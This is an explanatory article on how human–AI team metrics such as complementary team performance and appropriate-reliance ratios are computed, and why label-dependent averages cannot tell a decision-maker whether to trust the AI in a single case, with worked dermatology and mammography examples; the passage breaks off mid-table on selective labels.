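# Why performance metrics for human–AI teams cannot tell a decision-maker whom to trust in the case at hand

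## What do human–AI team metrics measure, and when can they be computed?

In research on AI-assisted decisions, a human–AI team is a person who must give an answer and an AI system that proposes one. For example, a dermatologist examines a photograph of a skin lesion while an image classifier rates the same photograph, or a loan officer reads an application alongside a model's estimate of the risk of default. The person normally makes the final decision and is responsible for the outcome. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such teams. They typically give the team a set of cases, compare its answers with the correct ones, and report a score.

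A dermatologist with a patient in the room has one lesion to judge. The classifier's output contradicts her assessment, and the biopsy result does not exist yet. How much a team score can help her depends on the data used to calculate it and when those data become available.

### One decision, from case to label

A case is one item to decide, here one lesion. When a case arrives, the dermatologist and the AI each produce an answer. The protocol is the fixed procedure by which the human consults the AI and the two answers become a team answer. It specifies, for instance, whether she must write down a first opinion before she sees the AI's. Decision time is the moment at which she has to commit. The label, also called ground truth, is the correct answer for the case. It becomes available only after decision time, perhaps a week later with the biopsy and perhaps never.

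Under the simplest protocols, the human either adopts the AI's answer (reliance) or keeps their own (self-reliance), so the team's answer is always one of the two. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) distinguishes these protocols from richer exchanges, in which the team can reach an answer that neither partner started with. For example, a team estimating a price can average its two figures, and a team choosing among several diagnoses can settle on one that neither partner proposed at first.

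### Loss and complementary team performance

Scoring starts from a loss, a number that is zero for a perfect answer and grows as the answer departs from the label. For a diagnosis the usual loss is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. For a house price it can be the size of the error in dollars. Given $N$ cases with labels $y_i$, each party's score is its average loss:

$$L_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat{y}_i^{D},\, y_i), \qquad D \in \{H,\ AI,\ T\}$$

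Here $\hat{y}_i^{D}$ is the answer that the human ($H$), the AI ($AI$) or the team ($T$) gave in case $i$. Every term of the sum includes the label $y_i$, so nobody can compute any of the three averages until the labels are known. A measure with this property is an ex-post metric.

The best-known team metric is complementary team performance, or CTP. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, take its definition from work that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. A team achieves CTP when its average loss is strictly below that of the human alone and of the AI alone:

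$$CTP = 1 \ \text{ if } \ L_T < \min(L_H, L_{AI}), \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The test is strict, and some of its results are odd. A team that only matches its better member fails. So does any team whose AI makes no errors on the test cases, because no loss can be lower than zero. Ferrario and colleagues point out that deferring to such an AI might still be a reliable procedure. But a weak judge paired with a weak model passes if their joint loss is even slightly lower than either's loss alone, and the test does not measure the size of the gain.

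### Potential and effect

Hemmer and colleagues also define two quantities to measure the gain. The complementarity potential is the most the team could improve on its better member. A perfect team would have a loss of zero, so the potential equals the better member's loss, $CP = \min(L_H, L_{AI})$. The complementarity effect is the improvement the team achieved, $CE = \min(L_H, L_{AI}) - L_T$. It is negative when the team does worse than its better member would have done alone.

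Each quantity splits into an inherent and a collaborative part. The inherent potential is what the team could gain just by picking the better of the two individual answers in every case. Where the AI is the better partner overall, it amounts to

$$CP^{inh} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max\left(0,\ \ell_i^{AI} - \ell_i^{H}\right)$$

which counts only the cases where the human, though worse on average, happens to be closer to the truth. The collaborative potential is the loss that would remain even after perfect picking:

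$$CP^{coll} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min\left(\ell_i^{H},\ \ell_i^{AI}\right)$$

The team can reduce that remainder only by producing a better answer than either partner had. The two terms sum to the AI's loss in every case. When the human is closer, they are $\ell^{AI} - \ell^{H}$ and $\ell^{H}$; when the AI is closer or the two tie, they are 0 and $\ell^{AI}$. Averaged over all cases, the total is therefore the average loss of the AI, which is the better partner.

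Their worked example has 25 cases, each with a set of possible answers, only one of which is right. Working alone, the AI errs on 13 cases and the human on 15, including 5 that both get wrong. Working together, they err on 9.

| Outcome when working alone | Cases | AI errors | Human errors | Team errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (human right or wrong) | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| AI wrong, human right | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
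| Both wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 13 | 15 | 9 |

The AI is the better partner and makes 13 errors alone, so the potential is 13. Both partners fail on 5 of those cases, so a team that always picked the partner who was right could avoid at most 8 errors. Those 8 are the inherent potential, and the other 5 are the collaborative potential. The actual team made 9 errors, so it achieved CTP with an effect of 4, or 31 percent of the potential.

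The total of 4 combines gains and losses. The human was right in 8 cases that the AI got wrong, but the team answered only 3 of these correctly, which gives an inherent effect of 3. Working together also produced correct answers in 3 cases that both partners had got wrong on their own. However, the team got 2 cases wrong that the AI alone would have got right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract these 2 from the 3 gained by working together, which leaves a collaborative effect of 1. A second team could also reach a total of 4 by correcting 4 of the AI's errors and introducing none, and CTP would not distinguish the two teams.

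With a graded loss, a single case can show both an inherent and a collaborative effect. Suppose a house is worth 700,000 dollars, the AI estimates 800,000 and the human 640,000, and the team takes the average, 720,000. If the AI is the better partner overall, the baseline is its error of 100,000. Switching to the human's estimate would reduce the error by 40,000, which is the inherent effect. Averaging reduces it by another 40,000, to 20,000, and this further reduction is the collaborative effect, because neither partner proposed 720,000.

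### Appropriate reliance

CTP and the complementarity effect concern the quality of the team's answers. Another group of measures concerns what the human did with the AI's advice. The two ratios that many later studies borrow come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They presuppose a protocol in which the human answers first, then sees the AI's answer, then answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

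- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the human's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the share in which the final answer is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the human's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the share in which the final answer is right.

A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. One can compute both for the 25-case example by treating the human's solo answers as first answers. The human was right and the AI wrong in 8 cases, and the final answer was right in 3 of them, so RSR is 3/8. The AI was right and the human wrong in 10 cases. If the 2 spoiled cases are both among these 10, RAIR is 8/10. This human usually accepts good advice but often fails to resist bad advice, which the complementarity effect of 4 alone would not show.

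The denominators leave out every case in which the two partners agreed at the start. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, a final answer that matches the AI's is no clear sign of reliance in those cases, because the person might have given it anyway. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, reports that Schemmer and colleagues count any pair of RSR and RAIR values that leads to CTP as appropriate. In their experiment with 200 participants, explaining the AI's advice changed how people took up correct advice (RAIR) but had no significant effect on how they resisted incorrect advice (RSR).

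Both ratios need labels, because their definitions depend on which answers were right and which were wrong. Both ratios also score a decision to rely on the AI by whether its answer turned out to be right, and not everyone accepts that as the proper test.

### Records

An ordinary accuracy score for an AI system needs two columns of data, the system's answers and the labels. Ferrario and colleagues rate those labels as easy to moderately difficult to collect, because many arrive through routine outcomes or periodic audits. Team metrics need more. Someone must also record what the human answered, what the AI answered (more than once, if either revised its answer during the exchange), which protocol was in force, and what the team finally decided. The requirements differ from one measure to the next:

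| Measure | Data required |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | The AI's answers and the labels |
| CTP, total potential and total effect | Average losses of the human alone, the AI alone and the team |
| Inherent and collaborative parts | The individual losses, matched case by case |
| RAIR and RSR | First answer, AI answer, final answer and label, matched case by case |
| Agreement and switch fractions | The answers only |

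The last row contains the exceptions. *Knowing About Knowing* defines the agreement fraction as the share of decisions that match the AI's answer, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer. An observer can compute both the same evening because neither requires knowing the correct answers, but for that reason neither can be used to judge whether people followed the AI in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the measures in use, excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

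The hardest item to obtain is often the human's own answer. In a clinic where the AI's rating appears on the screen together with the image, the doctor never forms an opinion without it, and no later biopsy will supply the opinion she would have had. Experimenters get round this by design. Some have a separate group of people work without the AI, which is enough for the averages in CTP. Most studies of appropriate reliance ask the same person twice: 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential protocol. (Novices took part in 20 of the 22 as well, so much of what researchers know about these ratios comes from people with no expertise in the task.)

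Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, the preprint of the paper on potential and effect, trained a model to predict house prices from the street, city, size and room counts of some 12,000 houses, but withheld the photographs from it. On the 15 houses set aside for the experiment, the model was off by 163,080 dollars on average. In two practice rounds, each participant gave an estimate, saw the model's, adjusted their own to form the team's estimate, and only then learned the true price. This produced four numbers per house. Such records can be called labelled joint data, meaning past cases for which the human's answer, the AI's answer and the label are all on record. The label itself involved a choice, since the "true" price in this data set is the listing price.

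### Comparing teams and protocols

Given such data, the metrics work well for researchers' intended purpose of finding out which kinds of team succeed and which protocols improve them. The largest study of this sort is a meta-analysis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. To put accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

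The teams did clearly better than the human alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is the comparison behind CTP. The second effect is small by the usual conventions, but its direction matters to anyone who sets up a team hoping to beat both members. The average team would have done better, on the performance measures these experiments used, by leaving the work to its stronger member.

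The pooled effect relative to the better partner was −0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced text, images or other open-ended content. Predictions such as diagnoses are decision tasks. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger than the evidence that teams beat both partners at creation. The creation estimate, though often cited as a gain, rests on 34 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

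Relative skill mattered even more. Teams gained (g = 0.46) where the human alone was better than the AI and lost (g = −0.54) where the AI was better. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss changed the task but kept the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73 percent) constant. People classifying birds from photographs scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, while people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with it. The bird team therefore achieved CTP, with an effect of 9 percentage points out of a potential 19. The review team had an effect of −4 points and did not achieve CTP, even though the AI improved its participants' scores by 14 points, compared with 9 for the bird team. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, but the averages alone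 cannot confirm this.

Most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Again, teams beat humans alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better partner (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out 8 outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so undetected extraction errors could shift these values somewhat.

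The recording problem also affects the update, where only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a result for the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the team achieved CTP, however good the labels are.

The two analyses offer some guidance on choosing a protocol. The 2024 analysis found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no significant effect on team performance. In the 2026 data, teams in which the human and AI handled different sub-tasks did better, relative to the better partner working alone, than teams that did not divide the work (p = 0.031), and explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these moderator results exploratory because they ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. Still, a hospital deciding how to introduce a diagnostic model can use findings like these,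 because it is choosing a procedure for thousands of future patients, and an average over past cases is the right sort of evidence for that choice.

### The objection

The dermatologist has to decide about one patient, and Ferrario and colleagues argue that CTP and related measures, including complementarity potential and complementarity effect, do not help her do this. These measures all depend on labels and summarize past performance over a set of cases, much as accuracy does for an AI system on its own. Someone who must decide now, without the label, cannot learn from them whether to rely on the AI, on their own judgment or on some other source of information. No one can directly observe whether the team is achieving complementarity while the decisions are being made, only afterwards.

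Ferrario and colleagues give past CTP a different role, as evidence that the team is a reliable process. But getting the label sooner would not make the metric a useful guide to the single case because, as they write, "if ground truth were available at decision time, AI predictions would be redundant". A dermatologist who already had the biopsy result could compute whether the classifier was right about this lesion, but she would no longer need the classifier.

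## Why does a good team score not say whom to trust in the next case?

Missing labels are only part of the difficulty. Suppose a clinic has tested its dermatologist and its classifier on the same 100 lesions, and biopsies have shown whether each was malignant or benign. The classifier was right on 80 lesions and the dermatologist, working without it, on 70. The classifier then rates a new patient's lesion benign, but the dermatologist thinks it is malignant. Even with these records, which are better than most real clinics have, the two scores give the dermatologist very little guidance about this lesion.

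### Same scores, different teams

A score counts errors but does not record which cases they fell on. Let $a$ be the number of lesions that both partners judged correctly. Then only the classifier was right on $80 - a$ lesions, only the dermatologist on $70 - a$, and neither on $a - 50$. None of these counts can be negative, so $a$ can be anything from 50 to 70. Here are three of the possibilities:

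| Errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only human right | Neither right | AI right when they disagree | Shared answer right | Best total for a chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 100% (10 of 10) | 78% (70 of 90) | 80 |
| Independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 63% (24 of 38) | 90% (56 of 62) | 94 |
| Separate | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 60% (30 of 50) | 100% (50 of 50) | 100 |

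With nested errors, the dermatologist misjudges every lesion that the classifier misjudges, and 10 more. With separate errors, the two never misjudge the same lesion. With independent errors, they misjudge the same lesion only as often as expected by chance, and both are right on 56 lesions (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same, so the partners agreed on every lesion in the "neither right" column.

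If errors are nested, the dermatologist should defer to the classifier in every disagreement. If they are independent, overriding the classifier would be correct in 14 of the 38 disagreements, and it would be very useful to know which 14. The last column gives the total for someone who always picked the right partner. The difference between that total and the classifier's 80 (0, 14 or 20 lesions) is what Hemmer and colleagues defined as inherent potential.

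The cases on which the partners agree also matter when the clinic decides whether to consult a third source, such as a colleague. If the partners' errors are separate, every agreed answer is right, so a second opinion is useful only in the 50 disagreements. If their errors are nested, the classifier is right in every disagreement, and the 20 remaining errors are among the 90 lesions on which the partners agree. The clinic should then seek second opinions on those 90 lesions instead. A clinic that knows only the partners' individual scores, 80 and 70, cannot tell which policy to adopt.

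Real data can look much like the middle row. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets of two-option judgments, ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake hotel reviews. On average, the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. The human and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, with the AI alone right in 21 percent of all cases and the human alone in 13 percent. By subtraction, both were right in roughly 56 percent and neither in roughly 10 percent. The AI was therefore right in about 62 percent of the disagreements, and when the two agreed, they were right about 85 percent of the time. These are averages over very different tasks, and it may be that no single team had this split.

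Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a way to measure how far two parties' errors coincide. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, independent parties would both be right or both be wrong in a share $c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ of cases, which is 0.62 in the example. Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

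The consistency is 0 for the independent row, 0.74 for the nested row and −0.32 for the separate row. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on line drawings and on pictures with swapped textures, and found that the consistency between people and networks was close to zero. It was higher between people, and higher still between networks. The networks are old and the pictures were deliberately strange, so the values may not hold in a clinic. But they are a reason for some caution about using a second model as the third source, since it may repeat the first one's errors.

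In a yes-or-no task, a clinic can work out its own row from the two scores and the share of cases in which the partners agree, which it can measure without labels. If the two agree on 62 of 100 lesions, then $a + (a - 50) = 62$, so $a = 56$. The clinic then knows how often the classifier is right when the two disagree, but not in which cases.

### Following the better partner every time

The classifier must be right in most of the disagreements in every row of the table, because lesions that both partners judged correctly or both misjudged don't affect the difference between their scores. The classifier's whole lead of 10 therefore comes from the disagreements, where it is right in exactly 10 more cases than the dermatologist, whatever $a$ is.

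So anyone who knows only the two scores should follow the classifier in this disagreement. The same applies to every later disagreement, because the scores do not change from case to case. A team that makes this best possible use of the scores gives the classifier's answer all 100 times and scores 80. That only equals its better partner's score, so the team does not achieve CTP.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put this in the language of decision theory. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who must choose between the human's recommendation and the AI's. If she knows how the two perform in general but sees nothing about the individual case, the best she can do is to pick one partner for all cases. Her expected score is then

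$$R_{\varnothing} = \max(\text{score of the human},\ \text{score of the AI})$$

Guo and colleagues call this the rational baseline, and CTP sets the same standard. They then let the decision-maker see the case and both recommendations before she chooses. Her expected score is then $R$, the most any human choosing between the two recommendations could achieve. The difference $R - R_{\varnothing}$ is the value of seeing the individual case.

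If a team of this kind did achieve CTP, its human must have gone against the better partner in some cases, guided by something other than the scores, and been right in more than half of them. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, measure how much the AI's contribution varies from case to case. They give the AI a weight between 0 and 1 in each case, according to how much it contributes to the final answer, and calculate the variance of the weights. The variance is zero for a team that always follows the AI and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a team that follows the AI in half its cases and the human in the other half.

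The result has an exception, because the variance is also zero when the weight is, say, 0.3 in every case. A team that estimates a quantity can average its two figures with fixed weights and beat both partners without telling one case from another. But the team cannot tell from the two average errors whether this will work. In the earlier house example, averaging helped because the AI was 100,000 dollars too high and the human 60,000 too low. If the human had instead been 60,000 too high, each partner's error would have been the same size as before, but the average would have been off by 80,000, and the team would have done better with the human's figure. The team needs labelled joint data, matched case by case, to find out whether averaging helps.

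### A team that scores 86

Now suppose that the dermatologist and the classifier make independent errors, and that the clinic also tests them together. The team is right on 86 lesions, so it has achieved CTP with an effect of 6.

The team could have reached 86 as follows. In 20 of the 38 disagreements the photograph was sharp, and the classifier was right on 18 of these. In the other 18 the photograph was poorly lit, and the dermatologist, who could also examine the skin itself, was right on 12. She had noticed that the classifier made more mistakes in bad light, so she followed it on the sharp photographs and kept her own answer on the poorly lit ones. This produced 18 + 12 = 30 correct answers, and the 56 lesions that both judged correctly bring the total to 86.

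A different dermatologist could get the same score with the same classifier while ignoring the light. She overrides the classifier in only 6 cases, where she knows the result of an earlier biopsy, and she is right in all 6, so her total is also 80 + 6 = 86. If a new patient has a dark photograph and no earlier biopsy, the dermatologist who watches the light would trust herself, and the one who relies on biopsy records would trust the classifier. Their scores are the same, so they can't be used to decide between the two. The effect of 6 is again a net figure, which could come from anything between 6 correct overrides with none mistaken and 14 correct with 8 mistaken.

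Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the same gain in team accuracy in an experiment can come from adopting correct advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Only the second would help a person decide when to override the AI.

Even if a detailed report explained how the team scored 86, including the pattern with the light, the dermatologist would still have to look at the new photograph to see which group her patient belongs to.

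### The rule for a single case

She needs a comparison that is specific to this lesion. Let $s$ stand for everything she has seen by decision time: the lesion, the photograph, the patient's history and both answers. If all errors are equally bad, the rule is

$$\text{follow the AI if } P(\text{AI right} \mid s) > P(\text{human right} \mid s)$$

and otherwise follow the human. The same comparison can include a third source if one is available. In a yes-or-no disagreement exactly one partner is right, so the two probabilities add up to 1. For a sharp photograph they are 90 percent for the classifier and 10 percent for the dermatologist. For a dark one they are 33 and 67. The figure of 63 percent for all disagreements is an average over both kinds of photograph and is accurate for neither.

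Guo and colleagues state the rule in terms of expected payoff, which matters when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the lesion has a 70 percent probability of being benign given $s$, and missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Accepting the classifier's "benign" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while treating the lesion as malignant has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The dermatologist should therefore order the biopsy, even though the classifier is more likely to be right.

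The rule compares two probabilities, and many systems supply only one of them. They display the AI's confidence, or prompt the user to be sceptical whenever that confidence falls below a threshold. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, object that a user may be even less likely to be right than a hesitant AI. If the classifier has a 60 percent chance of being right on lesions like this one and the dermatologist has a 55 percent chance, a warning against the classifier pushes her the wrong way. (Both figures can exceed 50 percent because they describe each partner's record on similar lesions, before anyone has compared the two answers. The higher one still identifies the better bet in a disagreement, by the same arithmetic as in the table.)

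Ma and colleagues therefore estimated, for each case, how likely the person was to be right and how likely the AI was. To estimate the person's probability, they inferred decision rules from a sample of the person's answers, let the person correct the rules, and checked how well the rules performed on similar cases with known labels. They tested the method with 293 participants, who predicted from census data whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants whose interface used both probabilities relied on the AI more appropriately than those who were given only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong.

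A cue is useful only if it separates the cases in which one partner is more likely to be right from those in which the other is. People do not always notice when a cue fails to do this. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments as well as the combined advice. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was correct. Participants who saw that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

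Following the AI the right number of times is not enough either. The dermatologist who watched the light followed the classifier in 20 of the 38 disagreements. Suppose a colleague also follows it in 20 but picks them at random. On average, she would be right in about 19 disagreements, compared with the dermatologist's 30, for a total of 75, which is worse than the classifier alone. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, because it comes from failing to tell the cases apart. They distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The colleague has no reliance loss. Hemmer and colleagues likewise argue that in high-stakes work such as medicine, a certain level of reliance "on average" is not enough, and experts must be able to identify the AI's incorrect suggestions.

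### Who is using the score?

The team's score of 86 is useful to a hospital manager who has to buy a system or choose a protocol, because that choice depends on overall performance. Berger and colleagues, for example, compared the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the human decides, with one in which the human and the AI judge separately and a second human breaks any tie. The tiebreak arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and it required the second human in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A manager can weigh that gain against the extra working hours without knowing anything about future patients. But the second human, who has to settle a disagreement over one lesion, can't use the 4.45 points to decide whether to trust the first human or the AI.

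The patient, by contrast, receives one answer and has to decide whether to accept it. Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as evidence, for patients, managers and regulators, that a team is reliable. A score of 86 out of 100 describes final answers like hers, so it is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that hers is right, provided that the past cases are comparable to her own. She can get a better estimate by asking whether the dermatologist and the classifier agreed. In the version of the example with the photographs, the team was right on 90 percent of the lesions on which the two agreed and on 79 percent of the others.

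The dermatologist cannot use the score in this way, because the team has no answer until she chooses one. Her choices in 38 disagreements are part of what the clinic measured. If she concludes from the 86 that the system works and follows the classifier from now on, the team will score 80. If she takes it as proof of her own good judgment and stops consulting the classifier, the team will score 70. The 86 applies only while she keeps choosing as she did during the test, and she cannot learn from the number how she did that.

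### Is an average better than nothing?

The classifier's score of 80 against 70 gives the dermatologist at least a reason to lean toward it. If she has no other information that bears on which of them is right, the classifier is the better choice. Guo and colleagues distinguish two things that a decision-maker has to get right: her belief, before she looks at the case, about how often the AI is correct, and her use of what she then sees. They suggest that the AI's accuracy on past cases can supply the first. But this guidance comes from the individual scores. A team score of 86, or a "yes" for CTP, gives no reason to favour either partner.

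Many people would probably do better if they gave the averages more weight. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice only 34 percent of the time when it was correct, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time when the advice was incorrect. Applying these rates to the pooled split gives total accuracy of about 74 percent, compared with 77 percent for always following the AI. When people kept their own answer in a disagreement, they were right only about 43 percent of the time. This is rough arithmetic on averages from ten tasks, and experts in a particular field may do better.

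The averages also determine how strong a cue must be to justify an override. If errors are independent, the classifier is right in 24 disagreements for every 14 in which the dermatologist is right, so the starting odds are 1.7 to 1 in its favour. A cue reverses these odds only if it is more than 1.7 times as common among the disagreements where she is right as among those where the classifier is right. Bad light was present in 12 of her 14 (86 percent) and in 6 of the classifier's 24 (25 percent), a ratio of 3.4, so it shifts the odds to 2 to 1 in her favour. If errors are nested, no cue can justify an override, because she is never right when the two disagree.

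The same test applies to whether a person sticks with her first answer. In the data from Berger and colleagues, people kept their answer in 80 percent of the disagreements in which they were right and in 66 percent of those in which the AI was right. Sticking with an answer was some evidence for it, since people did so 1.2 times as often when they were right as when the AI was. But the starting odds favoured the AI by 1.6 to 1, so this evidence was too weak to outweigh the AI's better record.

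## What happens when labels come late, for some cases only, or never?

The clinic had biopsy results for all 100 test lesions, and the dermatologist knows only from those results that the classifier is unreliable in bad light. Few real teams have labels for every case. In cancer screening, an overlooked tumour can take two years to be discovered. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and for some questions nobody ever establishes the right answer.

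### Late labels

A radiologist who recalls a woman after a screening mammogram learns from further tests whether the suspicion was right. If the radiologist clears a woman who has a tumour, the mistake may surface only when a doctor diagnoses the cancer months later. A cancer that screening did not detect is called an interval cancer if doctors diagnose it before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

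Interval cancers were the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two reading procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

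The first two rows below show results from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The other rows come from the final report.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists | Follow-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | Tests after recall |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% | Tests after recall |
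| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Up to two years |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Up to two years |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | Up to two years |

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening detected about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group. The trial team could count the detected cancers early, but it could not calculate sensitivity until it had the interval cancer counts. The final report came nearly five years after the first women joined.

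The trial had to show that AI-supported reading did not lead to over 20 percent more interval cancers than standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just inside the limit. Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, but the interval also includes an increase of up to 18 percent. The evidence that sensitivity rose is stronger (p = 0.031), though sensitivity would also rise if the AI found slow-growing tumours that would not have surfaced within two years.

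No group in the trial had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so nobody can work out from these results whether the team achieved CTP. A health service can still learn a good deal from them about which of the two procedures to use.

A single clinic would have to wait even longer to keep such a score up to date. At the trial's rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year with AI support can expect about 16 interval cancers among them. That number would typically vary by about 4 in either direction by chance alone, so the clinic could not detect a 20 percent change from one year's figures, even after the two-year wait.

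### When the score is out of date

While researchers wait for labels, the AI system can change. The MASAI radiologists used version 1.7 of the commercial product Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the final report. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 examinations with complete labels, which a Norwegian screening programme had carried out between 2009 and 2018.

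Both versions rate the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. The old one gave a 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that the radiologists had detected at screening, and the new one to 93.5 percent. For the 200 interval cancers, the share with a 10 hardly changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. But the new version gave a 10 to 23 interval cancers that the old one had rated lower, and a lower score to 24 that the old one had rated 10. In 20 of those 24 cases, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal, so the old version's rating would have been the only warning. A radiologist who knew only the two percentages would conclude that nothing had changed for interval cancers, although almost a quarter of them had gained or lost the top score.

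An update can also turn a good habit into a bad one. The dermatologist who watched the light scored 86 with the old classifier by keeping her own answer on the poorly lit photographs. Suppose the vendor retrains the classifier on dark images, and it now gets 10 more of the clinic's lesions right, all of them in bad light and all ones that the dermatologist also judges correctly. She doesn't know about the change and follows the same rule.

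| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 80 | 90 |
| Dermatologist alone | 70 | 70 |
| Team | 86 | 86 |
| Complementarity effect | +6 | −4 |
| Her overrides in bad light that are correct | 12 of 18 | 2 of 8 |

The classifier now agrees with her on the 10 lesions where it improved. The team already had those right, so its score stays at 86. In bad light, she is wrong in most of the remaining disagreements. The team no longer achieves CTP, and the clinic would do better to follow the classifier every time. A report on the old team would lead the clinic to the opposite policy.

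The mix of cases can change even if neither partner gets better or worse at judging a given photograph. In the original test, 20 disagreements concerned sharp photographs and 18 concerned dark ones. The old classifier was right in 90 percent of the sharp cases and 33 percent of the dark ones. If the clinic moves to a badly lit room and the split becomes 8 sharp and 30 dark, the classifier will be right in only about 17 of the 38, and the dermatologist will be the better partner.

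People also change as they gain experience with an AI. The radiologists in MASAI began working with the system in 2021, and anyone who has used it daily since then may know its typical mistakes better, or may look less carefully at mammograms it rates as harmless. The trial's figures describe readers with less experience of the system. The dermatologist could discover after a few months of biopsies that her rule about the light no longer works, and drop it. But she needs biopsy results to discover this, and she gets them only for the lesions she decides to biopsy.

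### Labels for some cases only

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court if released. A bank sees repayments only from applicants to whom it lent money, and a dermatologist gets biopsy results only for the lesions she decides to biopsy. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied this as the selective labels problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) faced it when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this work and explains that the labelled cases are a non-random sample that depends on earlier decisions, so a score based on them alone can be biased.

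The bias can reverse the ranking of the two partners. Suppose a dermatologist always keeps her own answer when she and the classifier disagree, and orders a biopsy only if she thinks a lesion is malignant:

| Classifier's answer | Her answer | Cases | Classifier right | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Malignant | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| Malignant | Benign | 20 | 16 | No |
| Total | | 40 | 24 | |

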